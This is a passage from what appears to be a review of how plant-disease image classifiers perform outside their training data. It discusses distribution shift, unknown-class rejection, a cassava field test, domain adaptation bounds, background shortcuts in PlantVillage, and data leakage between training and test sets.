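The extra classes also helped on 1,981 images from greenhouses not used in training. Mean average precision, a detection score that combines precision and recall, rose from 86.8% to 93.4%. But these images showed only the five target diseases, so the test didn't measure how the detector would respond to a problem nobody had anticipated.

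Another remedy is to reject photographs on which the model's confidence is low. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) tested this on a network that sorted apple leaves into five classes with a balanced accuracy (the average recall across classes) of 93.4%. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random apple leaf. Guessing gives 0.5. When the network's confidence was used as the rating, AUROC was 0.482 for cars and 0.415 for flowers, so the network tended to be more confident about flowers than about apple leaves. Further training with 1,600 unrelated images raised the figure for flowers to 0.952 and lowered balanced accuracy by about one point.

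A new disease on the same crop is harder to reject than a flower. In *PEOS-Net*, Jansi and Kavitha (2026) trained a model on eight classes of PlantVillage tomato leaves and tested it on two diseases they had left out, mosaic virus and yellow leaf curl. The model was 93.87% accurate on the eight classes it was trained on. But when the threshold was strict enough to catch 95% of the unknown leaves, the model also rejected 49% of the known ones. Three standard methods rejected about 63–64% of the known leaves to catch the same share of unknown ones. A looser threshold rejects fewer known leaves but accepts more unknown ones. Using only one of its two scores, the model wrongly rejected just 19 of 800 known leaves but accepted 741 of 1,000 unknown ones. All the images came from PlantVillage, so rejecting unknown diseases on farms could be harder still.

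### Early symptoms, new varieties and double infections

Some common changes on farms don't fit neatly into one kind of shift. Suppose a collection contains only severe rust and a farmer photographs mild rust. If the label is just "rust", this isn't a pure prevalence shift, because the photographs that go with the label have changed. It isn't necessarily a covariate shift either, since a faint yellow patch may have a different probability of being rust on this farm. If researchers had labelled the stages separately, "mild rust" would be an unknown class. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* also lists sub-population shift, in which data come from several groups whose proportions change, and this describes the rust example well if each stage is a group.

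A new crop variety can change both how plants look in photographs and what their appearance indicates about disease. Thapa, Snavely and colleagues (2020), in *The Plant Pathology 2020 challenge dataset to classify foliar disease of apples*, write that the symptoms of one disease can vary greatly between varieties because of leaf colour and physiology. Suppose that red flecks are natural in one variety and a sign of disease in another. For a model that receives only the photograph, a change of variety is a concept shift. If the model also received the name of the variety, the link between its inputs and the disease might not change. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes a related case, sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features change together but the remaining features keep the same relationship to those labels and features. Asking the farmer for the variety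 might therefore help, provided the training data covered it.

When a leaf has two infections and the training images showed only single ones, the kind of shift depends on whether the model can name more than one disease. If it must choose one, the combination is an unknown class. If it can name several, the combination may be just a new mixture of familiar conditions, as long as each disease looks the same as it does alone.

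That condition may not hold. *Hyperspectral image analysis for classification of multiple infections in wheat*, which used images recorded at many wavelengths, reports 84% accuracy for yellow rust alone and 71.8% for yellow rust with mildew. Accuracy was much lower for yellow rust with Septoria, a fungal disease. There were few such leaves, and their symptoms varied because the two infections peaked at different times.

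Leaves with more than one disease can also be difficult to classify without any shift. Thapa and colleagues trained a network on apple leaves photographed in an orchard and tested it on a random fifth of the same collection. It was 97% accurate overall but only 51% accurate on leaves with more than one disease. The collection had only 187 such leaves, with about 37 in the test set, so the 51% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points. According to *Identification of Multiple Diseases in Apple Leaf*, a later combination of three networks was 90% accurate on such leaves.

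### A cassava detector in the field

The largest drops so far involved models trained on photographs of detached leaves. In *A Mobile-Based Deep Learning Model for Cassava Disease Diagnosis*, Ramcharan, McCloskey and colleagues (2019) found a large drop even though their training images came from fields. Their model draws a box around each leaflet of a cassava leaf and names its condition. The farmers' app Nuru was later based on this model.

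The training collection had 2,415 photographs, taken with a Sony digital camera in experimental fields in Tanzania. It covered seven classes: three diseases, two kinds of mite damage, nutrient deficiency and healthy leaves. Experts had picked the images with the clearest and most severe symptoms. Ramcharan and colleagues wanted to know whether a model trained on these could detect milder cases, which would allow earlier treatment. They trained on 80% of the images and held out the rest.

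For the field test, an expert chose 120 leaves, 40 each with mosaic disease, brown streak disease and green mite damage. Half of each group had mild symptoms and half had pronounced ones. Together the leaves had 742 leaflets. The team photographed every leaf with a phone and ran the model on a desktop computer. They also ran the app live on a Samsung Galaxy S5 and recorded its screen for ten seconds per leaf.

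The test conditions were easier than in ordinary use. The team wiped water and dirt off the leaves, shaded them with an umbrella when it was sunny, and held the phone parallel to the leaf with every leaflet in view. In all the experiments, a box appeared only if the model's confidence score was at least 85%.

| Test images | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images | 94.0% | 67.6% | 0.79 |
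| Phone photographs, pronounced symptoms | 91.9% | 39.3% | 0.54 |
| Phone video, pronounced symptoms | 89.6% | 39.8% | 0.48 |
| Phone photographs, mild symptoms | 75.0% | 16.8% | 0.26 |
| Phone video, mild symptoms | 81.2% | 15.8% | 0.25 |

On photographs of pronounced symptoms, the model's answers were about as reliable as before, but it missed most of the diseased leaflets. (Some of the averages seem to contain errors. The preprint, *Assessing a mobile-based deep learning model for plant disease surveillance* (2018), has results for each disease, and these suggest that the precision figures for photographs and video are swapped at both levels of severity. The precision of 91.9% should then be 89.6%. The recall of 39.8% should be about 34%.)

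Mosaic disease had the steepest fall in recall, from 68.2% on held-out images to 33.6% on phone photographs of pronounced symptoms and 4.4% on mild ones. Mild mosaic lacks the leaf distortion that makes severe mosaic easy to recognise. The model often mistook mild mosaic for brown streak, and cassava researchers also have difficulty telling the two apart in the field.

The test combined several kinds of shift. Recall fell from 39.3% on phone photographs of pronounced symptoms to 16.8% on photographs of mild ones. Both sets were taken using the same procedure, so the stage of the disease is the likely cause. Disease stage can't explain as much of the earlier fall from 67.6% to 39.3%, because the training images also showed pronounced symptoms. A covariate shift from the new camera and framing probably contributed to that fall, but even the "pronounced" test leaves may have been milder than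 the training images, which showed the most severe cases available. The study changed these factors together, so its results don't show how much each one mattered.

The 85% threshold probably contributed too. Suppose the model gives a diseased leaflet a confidence of 90% in a photograph from the original camera and 80% in one from the phone. Its best answer is correct both times, but with the phone no box appears and the leaflet counts as missed. A general loss of confidence would therefore reduce recall and leave precision fairly high, which matches the results. Lowering the threshold would have let the model detect more diseased leaflets but reduced precision. It would not have helped where the model confidently gave the wrong disease. The study reports only one threshold, so the size of the threshold's effect is unknown. Ramcharan and colleagues advise tuning such models for recall.

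The high precision could also be much lower in a field where most plants are healthy. Every leaf in the field test was diseased, so the model could confuse one disease with another but could not raise a false alarm on a healthy plant.

The recall figures, however, may understate how useful the app is, because they count leaflets and a farmer may need only one correct box per leaf. If each leaf has six leaflets and errors are independent, a recall of 39.3% would give at least one correct box on 95% of leaves, and a recall of 16.8% would do so on 67%. The true percentages of leaves are probably lower, because the app tends to miss leaflets on the same leaf together.

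Ramcharan and colleagues also report 80.6% accuracy on the phone photographs of pronounced symptoms, twice the recall on the same leaflets. They define accuracy as the share of examples where the prediction matches the label. Because all the leaflets were diseased, that should equal the overall recall, so the accuracy figure probably leaves out leaflets where the model drew no box. Anyone who read only the accuracy would miss these undetected leaflets, which are the main failure.

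Ramcharan and colleagues recommend training on mild cases to detect mild disease. They add that labelling these cases may require PCR tests, which detect a pathogen's genetic material, because some viral diseases look alike when symptoms are mild.

### Why theory can't replace field labels

It would be convenient to calculate a model's error on farms from its held-out score and a pile of unlabelled farm photographs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that comes close to this for tasks with two classes, such as healthy and diseased. For a model h, a source S (the research collection) and a target T (the farm), it is:

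ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the model's error rate on the farm.
- ε_S(h) is its error rate on the research collection, which the held-out score estimates.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two sets of photographs. Take any two models of the same type as h and compare how often they disagree on S with how often they disagree on T. The divergence is twice the largest such difference, so it ranges from 0 to 2.
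- λ is the lowest total error, on S plus T, that any single model of this type can achieve.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. The farm error of h is at most the farm error of h* plus the rate at which the two models disagree on farm images. By the definition of divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than their disagreement rate on source images, which is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

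Researchers can estimate the divergence without any diagnoses by training a classifier to tell which setting each unlabelled image came from. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. If one set shows leaves on grey paper and the other shows leaves in a field, the classifier could separate them by background alone. The divergence would then be close to 2, and the bound would limit the farm error only to about 100%.

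Estimating the divergence from a limited number of images adds a further margin, which grows with the model's flexibility, usually measured by its VC dimension. If the VC dimension were five million, about the number of weights in GoogLeNet, the margin would exceed 100% unless there were more than three billion images from each setting.

Even with unlimited images, λ would remain unknown, because calculating it requires correct labels from the farm. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls this term "nonestimable". In an extreme case, the farm's photographs might look exactly like the collection's, but every pattern that meant "diseased" in the collection would mean "healthy" on the farm, and vice versa. A model with no errors on the collection would then be wrong about every plant on the farm. Its source error and the divergence would both be zero, and only λ, which would be 1,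 would reflect the failure.

Some methods try to reduce the divergence by training a network to represent images from both settings in the same way. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) points out that this can match images with different labels, even while the source error stays low. For example, the network might represent farm leaves with rust like collection leaves with scab. Low divergence therefore can't establish that a model works on a farm unless someone has also diagnosed some of the farm's plants.

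### Measuring the gap with the Discriminative Difficulty Distance

Arima, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *DDD*, propose a more practical measure for plant diseases, the Discriminative Difficulty Distance. It is meant to show how hard a set of test images will be for a model trained on another set. They used 244,063 images of cucumber, tomato, eggplant and strawberry leaves from 27 agricultural experiment stations in Japan, with the training and test images from different locations. The method has four steps:

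1. A network called an encoder turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises its appearance.
2. For each disease j in the test set, the program averages the vectors of all its images.
3. For each disease i in the training set, it calculates the average distance from that disease's images to the test average for j. It then converts these distances into similarities between 0 and 1, which for each j add up to 1 over all the training diseases.
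4. It compares the similarities with the answers of a separately trained classifier. If test images of gray mold are close to training images of leaf mold, for example, the classifier should often confuse the two.

Arima and colleagues call the agreement in the last step a correlation, but they calculate it as a cosine similarity, which is never negative here and can be well above zero even for a useless measure. If the classifier chooses only among the crop's C classes, a method that gave every pair of diseases the same similarity would score at least 1/√C. The table compares this minimum with the published results.

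| Test crop | Minimum for equal similarities | General-purpose encoder | Best encoder trained on another crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 0.30 | 0.232 | 0.717 (tomato) |
| Tomato | 0.29 | 0.468 | 0.745 (eggplant) |
| Eggplant | 0.38 | 0.544 | 0.909 (cucumber) |
| Strawberry | 0.50 | 0.714 | 0.896 (cucumber) |

The general-purpose encoder, trained on everyday photographs, did worse on cucumber than a measure with no information would have. Further training on another crop's diseases improved the agreement for every test crop, so some of what an encoder learns about disease on one plant seems to carry over to others. The agreement may be somewhat too high, though, because the encoders and the classifier had the same architecture and the classifier's training set included the images used for each encoder.

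The method also needs labeled test images. Somebody has to diagnose the images before researchers can average them by disease, and researchers could use those diagnoses to measure the model's accuracy directly. The distances may still help identify which diseases need more varied training images, but they don't translate into an expected accuracy. Arima and colleagues note that they can only evaluate diseases that both sets of images include. The method therefore can't measure the risk from a disease missing from the training set.

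## Shortcuts: high scores from cues that are not the disease

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in a dataset but has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if technicians photographed every scabby apple leaf under cloud and every healthy one in sunshine, a network could tell them apart by the brightness of the paper behind the leaf. It would score well on held-out images but could fail on a farmer's photographs. PlantVillage contains such cues. It is less clear how much networks trained on it rely on these cues, or how much of the drop from 99% to 31% the cues explain.

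### How shortcuts differ from overfitting and shift

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) classifies what a model has learned according to which images it works on.

| What the model relies on | Training images | Held-out images | Images from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peculiarities of the training images (overfitting) | Works | Fails | Fails |
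| A shortcut | Works | Works | Fails |
| Signs of the disease | Works | Works | Works |

Because a held-out test can reveal overfitting but not shortcuts, the 98% accuracy that Mohanty and colleagues reached after training on only a fifth of PlantVillage is good evidence only against overfitting.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcuts with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on held-out images with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the positions changed. It had learned position instead of shape, and either was enough to classify the training images correctly. They also describe a pneumonia detector that did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal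 token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others.

A shortcut relies on a link between a cue and the label in one set of images, and does no harm until a distribution shift breaks that link. A shift can also reduce the accuracy of a model that uses no shortcuts, for instance when symptoms are milder than any in the training images.

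In leaf photographs, shortcuts can come from background bias or capture bias. Background bias comes from a natural link between a subject and its surroundings, as when a network fails to recognise a cow on a beach because the cows in its training images stood on grass. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) attributes capture bias to the camera and to the photographer's preferences for viewpoint and lighting. Noyan expected little background bias in PlantVillage because its leaves were photographed on grey paper, which has no natural link with apple scab. But capture bias can still make the paper informative about the disease label, because the same light falls on the paper and the leaf.

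### Diagnosis from eight border pixels

To measure this, Noyan reduced each PlantVillage image to eight pixels, one from each corner and one from the middle of each side. Noyan then trained a random forest, in which many simple decision trees vote on the answer, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest, without tuning any settings. As a control, Noyan repeated the procedure on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on uniform backgrounds. Noyan also trained forests on a single number per image, a measure of its blur.

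| Input | Accuracy | Random guessing | Always choosing the most common class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pixels, PlantVillage | 49.0% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Eight pixels, handwritten digits | 11.7% | 10% | 11% |
| Blur of the whole image, PlantVillage | 11.7% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Blur of the leaf only, PlantVillage | 10.0% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Blur of the background only, PlantVillage | 10.8% | 2.6% | 10% |

The eight pixels gave the right label for almost half the PlantVillage images, nearly five times as many as always choosing the most common class would. The method did not score high on the digits, where the background is uninformative. The link between background and label in PlantVillage probably arose because the technicians picked leaves from plots with a single disease, so leaves photographed in one session, on the same paper and in the same light, would often share a label.

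But the 49% doesn't measure how well the background paper reveals disease. The orange-tree leaves all share one label, so a random forest could classify them all correctly by recognising the session in which the technicians photographed them. The split was also random, so photos of one leaf on the same sheet of paper could be in both the training and test sets. And some border pixels may show leaf, because the photographers cropped the images closely. On the other hand, eight pixels are less than 0.1% of the background, so a network that receives the whole image has far more background to use.

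The blur results are weaker evidence. Noyan compares them with the 2.6% expected from random guessing, but they are close to the 10% from always choosing the most common class. Blur may still carry some information, since a forest trained on a useless number would tend to guess each class about as often as it occurs and score roughly 5%. A run with shuffled labels would have given the right baseline. In the leaf-only result, measured blur may also partly reflect the disease itself, because a leaf covered in small spots has more sharp edges than a smooth one.

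### Training without colour or backgrounds

Mohanty and colleagues tested for such cues in 2016 by training networks on greyscale images and on images without backgrounds. They wanted to know whether the networks learned the "notion" of plant disease or only the biases of the collection. The best macro-F1 was 0.993 in colour, 0.980 in greyscale and 0.993 without backgrounds.

These scores can't rule out capture bias, because each version of the images kept some of it. Greyscale images still show how bright the paper was and how sharp the photograph is. Images without backgrounds still show the light on the leaf, although the script that removed the backgrounds also corrected colour casts, which were very strong in parts of the collection. Mohanty and colleagues trained a new network on each version, so each network could learn whatever cues remained. They then tested it on held-out images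 from the same collection, where those cues still worked.

The experiment shows that a network can reach 99% without the background, but a network trained on complete images may still use it. Removing backgrounds also didn't make the network reliable elsewhere, since the model that scored 31.40% on the first set of web images was trained without them.

### From a usable cue to a failure in the field

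The argument that shortcuts explain poor field performance has four premises:

1. The training collection contains a cue that predicts the label but isn't a sign of disease.
2. Training rewards the network for using this cue.
3. The trained network does use it.
4. In the field the cue is missing or goes with other labels, so accuracy falls.

Noyan's eight-pixel result shows that PlantVillage contains such a cue. A network can learn to use the cue if doing so lowers the training loss, and how much it lowers the loss depends on what the network has already learned. Once the network assigns the correct class a probability of 0.99 from lesions alone, the loss is about 0.01, and the colour of the paper can't reduce it much further. Likewise, if the network learns the colour of the paper first, learning to use lesions lowers the loss only a little.

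A dataset can therefore contain a shortcut that the trained networks don't use. The eight pixels give 49% accuracy and the networks reach 99%, so the networks must use more than those pixels, and they might not use them at all. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about the trained networks themselves.

### Feature visualisation and heat maps

Feature visualisation starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to strengthen the response of one unit in the network. The final picture shows what the unit responds to. In *How Convolutional Neural Networks Diagnose Plant Disease*, Toda and Okura (2019) applied this method to a network trained on PlantVillage, with about 97% accuracy. Many of the pictures were edgeless patterns of green, yellow and brown, the colours of leaves and lesions. Others contained pink and blue, which Toda and Okura attribute to the background.

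They also identified the six units that contributed most to a diagnosis of tomato early blight. Pictures for these units combined the yellow and brown of the disease with the purple and blue of the background. The same units raised the scores for bacterial spot and target spot, which look similar to early blight, but barely changed or even lowered the scores for septoria leaf spot and mite damage. If the units had responded only to the background paper, we would not expect their effects to depend on how similar the symptoms look. The network therefore seems to have used lesions, and probably the background as well.

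A heat map marks the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's answer. One way to make one is to cover each part in turn and record how much the answer changes. Toda and Okura found that several heat-map methods highlighted lesions in example images of three diseases. In misclassified images, the maps tended to highlight the background and the outline of the leaf, as one would expect if misleading backgrounds had caused some of the errors.

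Heat maps have limits as evidence. Toda and Okura got different maps from different methods and network layers, and judged them by how well they matched lesions marked by hand. They would therefore have rated a map poorly if it correctly showed the network relying on the paper behind the leaf. Heat maps also show where in the image the network gets its information, but not what that information is. A highlighted lesion might matter for its shape or for its brightness, which depends partly on the lighting.

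### The Background Bias Coefficient

Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026), in *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0*, tested a trained network on backgrounds alone. They used 20,638 PlantVillage images of tomato, potato and pepper leaves in 15 classes. The network was right for 98.97% of the original test images, 96.62% with the background removed and 23.58% with the leaf removed. From these results they calculate a Background Bias Coefficient:

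(accuracy on originals − accuracy on backgrounds) / accuracy on originals = (98.97 − 23.58) / 98.97 = 0.762

A value closer to 1 means less dependence on the background. This test comes closer than Noyan's to measuring how much a model uses the background, because Molhi and colleagues tested a network that had also learned from leaves. Noyan instead trained a new model on the background, which shows what information is available there.

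The 23.58% is well above the 6.7% expected from guessing, but always choosing the most common class would score 15.5%. The difference is clearer in macro-F1, which was 0.26 on backgrounds alone and would be about 0.02 with that strategy, so the network did get some information from these images.

Some of that information may come from the leaf rather than the background. Removing a leaf leaves its outline, and Molhi and colleagues identified leaves by colour, so brown lesions may have stayed in the "background". Both faults would make the network seem more dependent on the background than it is. The test could also understate that dependence, because an image with a hole in place of the leaf is unfamiliar. A network might fail on such an image and still use the background when the leaf is present.

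The network kept 98% of its accuracy with the leaf alone and 24% with the background alone. These shares add up to more than 100% because either one alone is enough for some images. Molhi and colleagues therefore can't conclude from 0.762 that about 76% of the network's predictive ability comes from the leaf.

The coefficient also comes from a network trained in an unusual way. In the last stage of training, a third of the images had no background and another third had random backgrounds, to discourage the network from relying on the paper background. Molhi and colleagues report no coefficient from before this stage, so the result doesn't show how much the stage helped or how much an ordinary PlantVillage network depends on backgrounds.

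They write that Mohanty and colleagues did not assess whether predictions relied on background cues, although Mohanty's background-free experiments were an attempt to do so. They also call their work the first empirical quantification of background bias in plant disease recognition, but only the coefficient seems to be new. Noyan had measured the bias in the same dataset four years earlier, and *Plant Disease Classification Using Hybrid Features* had already introduced a metric for whether a leaf disease classifier bases its predictions on the right regions.

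### Changing the suspected cue

A stronger test changes the suspected cue and measures how the model's answers change. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) did this in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, using discs cut from the leaves of healthy sugar beet plants and plants infected with Cercospora leaf spot. Each disc lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. A network trained on images recorded at many wavelengths told healthy from infected discs with 99% balanced accuracy.

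Heat maps showed that the network identified infected discs mainly from the agar around them, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar did reflect light differently around infected discs. Schramowski and colleagues then trained a corrected network with a penalty for relying on anything outside the leaf. They tested both networks on images in which a uniform fill replaced the agar.

| Test images | Original network | Corrected network |
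|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 95% |
| Agar replaced by the average background value | 81% | 87% |
| Agar replaced by the average value of whole images | 50% | 82% |

With one of the fills, the original network did no better than guessing. The corrected network reached 95% accuracy from the leaf alone, so a network can rely on a shortcut even when the real signs of disease would give almost the same accuracy. Some of the original network's drop in accuracy may be due to the strange fill, since the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points. The study took place entirely in the laboratory, so it doesn't show how much the shortcut would reduce accuracy on a farm.

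An experiment can confirm that a model has gone wrong without identifying the cue. Wang (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset*, ran a detector for six grape diseases on 5,156 images of cassava, maize and tomato. It drew 12,221 boxes around supposed grape diseases and labelled 65.7% of them mosaic virus, which accounted for just 4.9% of the training boxes. The training boxes for mosaic virus mostly enclosed whole leaves, while those for the other diseases enclosed single lesions.

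Wang suspected that box size caused the problem. Shrinking the mosaic boxes to a quarter of their area and retraining cut the false mosaic detections by 66%. But when Wang enlarged the black rot boxes to whole-leaf size, the retrained detector didn't label a single image as black rot. Box size therefore affects the severity of the problem but doesn't create it. Another explanation, that large green areas trigger the mosaic label, also failed when Wang tested it, and the cue remains unknown. On held-out grape images, mosaic virus had the highest score of the six diseases, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

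A more precise experiment changes only one cue. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers added four purple dots to synthetic images of skin and measured the change in the probability a model assigned to cancer. The dots imitate marks dermatologists draw on skin, which may be more common around serious lesions. An equivalent test for PlantVillage would replace the grey paper behind each leaf with black paper and count how many diagnoses change.

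Even a shortcut that a network clearly uses may explain only part of the accuracy lost in the field. If the background were the main problem, a PlantVillage network should do well on plain-background images from another collection. *Advancing plant disease classification using an attention-based CNN* reports such a test with two maize diseases. On images with black backgrounds, the model recognised 100% of northern leaf blight but only 20.85% of gray leaf spot. With white backgrounds, the figures were 96.69% and 24.25%. Both averages are about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes.

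Plain backgrounds did not prevent the failure, and their colour made little difference. The cause could be capture bias in the leaf itself or a difference in symptoms. A model trained on PlantDoc's web images and tested on PlantVillage also recognised most of the northern leaf blight (88.44%) and little of the gray leaf spot (8.58%). The better results on blight may therefore be unrelated to how the technicians took the PlantVillage photographs.

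### Equal scores, different models

Evidence that one network uses a shortcut may not apply to another. Kang (2025) found in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* that the training method strongly affected how much models with the same architecture relied on irrelevant cues.

Even the same training method can produce different models. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They trained 50 copies of a network on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Held-out accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, accuracy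 averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's held-out accuracy did little to predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

They found a similar pattern in ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two copies had almost the same calibration (how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

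D'Amour and colleagues distinguish shortcuts that improve the held-out score from those that barely affect it. The network that used the agar scored 99% and the corrected one 95%, so anyone choosing by held-out score would choose the network with the shortcut. With PlantVillage, held-out scores were almost the same with and without backgrounds, so choosing by score barely favours a network that uses the background paper. Networks trained in the same way could therefore depend on that paper to different degrees without the held-out score showing it.

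Underspecification doesn't explain most of a large drop. In the pixelation test, average accuracy fell by 56 points, far more than the copies differed from one another. But underspecification means that a field test result applies only to the network tested. If developers retrain an app's model with a new seed, its performance on farms may change even if its held-out score doesn't.

### How adding field images can create a shortcut

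Adding field images seems an obvious way to weaken the link between paper and label, but it can introduce a new one. Ferentinos's network reached its 99.53% on a collection that mixed laboratory and field images. Noyan counted the sources of its 58 classes:

| Source of the images | Classes |
|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 28 |
| Field only | 18 |
| Both | 12 |

A network that can distinguish field images from laboratory images can rule out 28 classes for every field image and 18 for every laboratory image. This alone would raise the accuracy of random guessing only from 1.7% to about 3%. It helps much more when two diseases look alike and one has only field images while the other has only laboratory images, because the network can then tell them apart by the background.

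Networks can probably tell the two types apart easily. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) reports that modern networks readily recognise which collection an image came from, using differences that people may not notice. Noyan concludes that the network will learn to use the source of the images, but again, a network doesn't necessarily use a cue just because it can. Other researchers can't easily check whether this one does, because the collection isn't public.

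The held-out images had the same link between class and source (laboratory or field), so the 99.53% accuracy may be inflated. Ferentinos's transfer tests don't have this problem, because a network trained only on laboratory images can't learn to associate field backgrounds with particular diseases. To remove the link from a mixed collection, researchers would need a similar ratio of laboratory to field images in every class.

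## Independent test data: repeated leaves and shared farms

Even on field images, a model can get an unrealistically high score if the test images come from the same farms as the training images. Researchers at Hosei University in Tokyo trained models on field images. The models scored 95–99% on held-out images from the same farms, about as high as the usual scores on PlantVillage, but only 37–88% on images from other farms.

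The held-out images were too closely related to the training images. A test image is independent if it is drawn separately from the population on which people will use the model. Two photographs of one leaf are not separate draws, and neither are photographs of two leaves taken on the same bench in the same hour. Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches training and inflates the score.

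Test images can also depend on one another, for example when they all come from a few farms. This makes the score much less certain than it would be with the same number of independent images, though it doesn't inflate the score on average.

### Repeated leaves in PlantVillage

PlantVillage usually has several photographs of each leaf. Suppose every leaf has five, and the photographs are split at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing. For any test photograph, the chance that the other four of the same leaf are also in the test set is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, so almost every test image would have a near copy in the training set.

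Mohanty and colleagues avoided most of this problem. For 41,112 of their 54,306 images, they knew which photographs showed the same leaf, and they kept them on the same side of every split. The other 24% could still leak, but this can't have raised the score much. Even if the model had classified all of those in the test set correctly, its 99.35% overall accuracy would imply about 99.1% on the rest. The same kind of model was right on only 31% of web images, so grouping by leaf is not enough to make a test predict performance elsewhere. Different leaves from one plot still share a camera, a variety and often a day's weather.

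Later studies don't always make clear whether they grouped images by leaf. *Multi-output Deep-Supervised Classifier Chains for Plant Pathology* describes an 80–20 split of PlantVillage without mentioning such grouping. Some copies of the dataset also make grouping difficult. The copy distributed with TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, is a single set of 54,303 images with filenames and labels but no field identifying the leaf. A copy that Mohanty and Salathé published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, identifies each leaf and provides a split that keeps photographs of the same leaf together. It also includes a warning that separating them will bias the evaluation.

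*Toward an Optimal Configuration for Tree Species Classification from Bark Images* (2026) compared two ways of splitting the same photographs into training and test sets. Accuracy was 91.9% when all the images of a tree stayed in the same set and 99.2% when the images were split at random. The random split, which can put near copies of training images in the test set, therefore hid about nine in ten of the errors.

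### Duplicates and shared sessions in other collections

Some collections contain exact copies. Ahmed and Abbas (2026), in *CropCop*, audited 117,546 plant images already divided into training, validation and test folders. They found 3,233 pairs of duplicates in different folders, 2,876 of them exact copies. They removed duplicates and made a new split that kept related images together, on which their best model was 98.51% accurate.

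Removing duplicates left in place the cues that come from an image's source. In the cleaned collection, a classifier given only technical metadata was right 20.62% of the time, and one given only the borders and framing was right 23.74% of the time. Random guessing among the 120 classes would be right 0.83% of the time. Ahmed and Abbas state that their results don't establish performance on unseen farms.

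Duplicates can also make two collections look independent when they are not. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) used a short numerical fingerprint of each picture to compare a maize collection with PlantVillage, and 3,852 of the 4,188 maize images matched exactly. Anyone who trained a model on PlantVillage and used the maize collection as an outside test would be testing mostly on training images.

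Images from the same session, meaning one farm or greenhouse on one day, can leak information even if they aren't copies. Kang (2026), in *Environmental sensor readings in two crop disease image datasets identify the session*, examined 5,767 greenhouse images, each with a series of sensor readings. Many images shared the same readings, so there were only 780 distinct series. Of the shared series, 98.4% appeared with only one disease, so a model could often name the disease by recognising the session.

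An earlier study trained a network on this collection's photographs and sensor readings and reported a macro-F1 of 0.904. On the same test set, Kang's random forest reached 0.910 using only the date and time. That score is partly inflated because half of the test images also appeared in the training or validation sets, both of which Kang used for training. To isolate the effect of shared sessions, Kang made new splits. A random forest given only the sensor readings scored 0.885 on a random split and 0.653 when Kang kept all images with the same readings in the same set.

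### Scores on the same farms and on unseen farms

An unseen-farm test uses images from farms that contributed no training images. The Hosei group, which also developed the Discriminative Difficulty Distance, has run several such tests.

Saikawa, Cap and colleagues (2019), in *AOP*, trained a network to classify cucumber leaves as healthy or as having one of seven diseases. They used 48,775 images, including 9,115 from other farms for the final test. Shibuya (2022), in *Evaluation and Investigation of an Automatic Plant Disease Diagnosis System*, extended the comparison to four crops and a reported total of 221,842 images, although the counts listed for each crop add up to 241,215. Wayama, Sasaki and colleagues (2024), in *Investigation to answer three key questions concerning plant pest identification*, ran a similar comparison for insect and mite damage, with 9,161 training images and 2,190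 test images.

| Study and task | Classes | Accuracy: same farms | Accuracy: other farms | Macro-F1: same farms | Macro-F1: other farms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saikawa and colleagues, cucumber | 8 | 97.5% | 40.3% | – | – |
| Shibuya, strawberry | 4 | 99.6% | 88.3% | 0.995 | 0.876 |
| Shibuya, tomato | 10 | 99.1% | 84.1% | 0.990 | 0.652 |
| Shibuya, eggplant | 7 | 98.9% | 81.6% | 0.989 | 0.763 |
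| Shibuya, cucumber | 10 | 98.8% | 61.7% | 0.982 | 0.453 |
| Wayama and colleagues, pests on four crops | 13 | 95.2% | 36.5% | 0.904 | 0.341 |

The same-farm scores are all high, but they are poor predictors of the scores on other farms. The scores for Shibuya's four crops are within one percentage point of each other on the same farms but spread across 27 points on other farms. In Saikawa's test images from other farms, the most common disease makes up 37%, so a program that always named that disease would score almost as well as the reported 40.3%, if that average counts every image equally.

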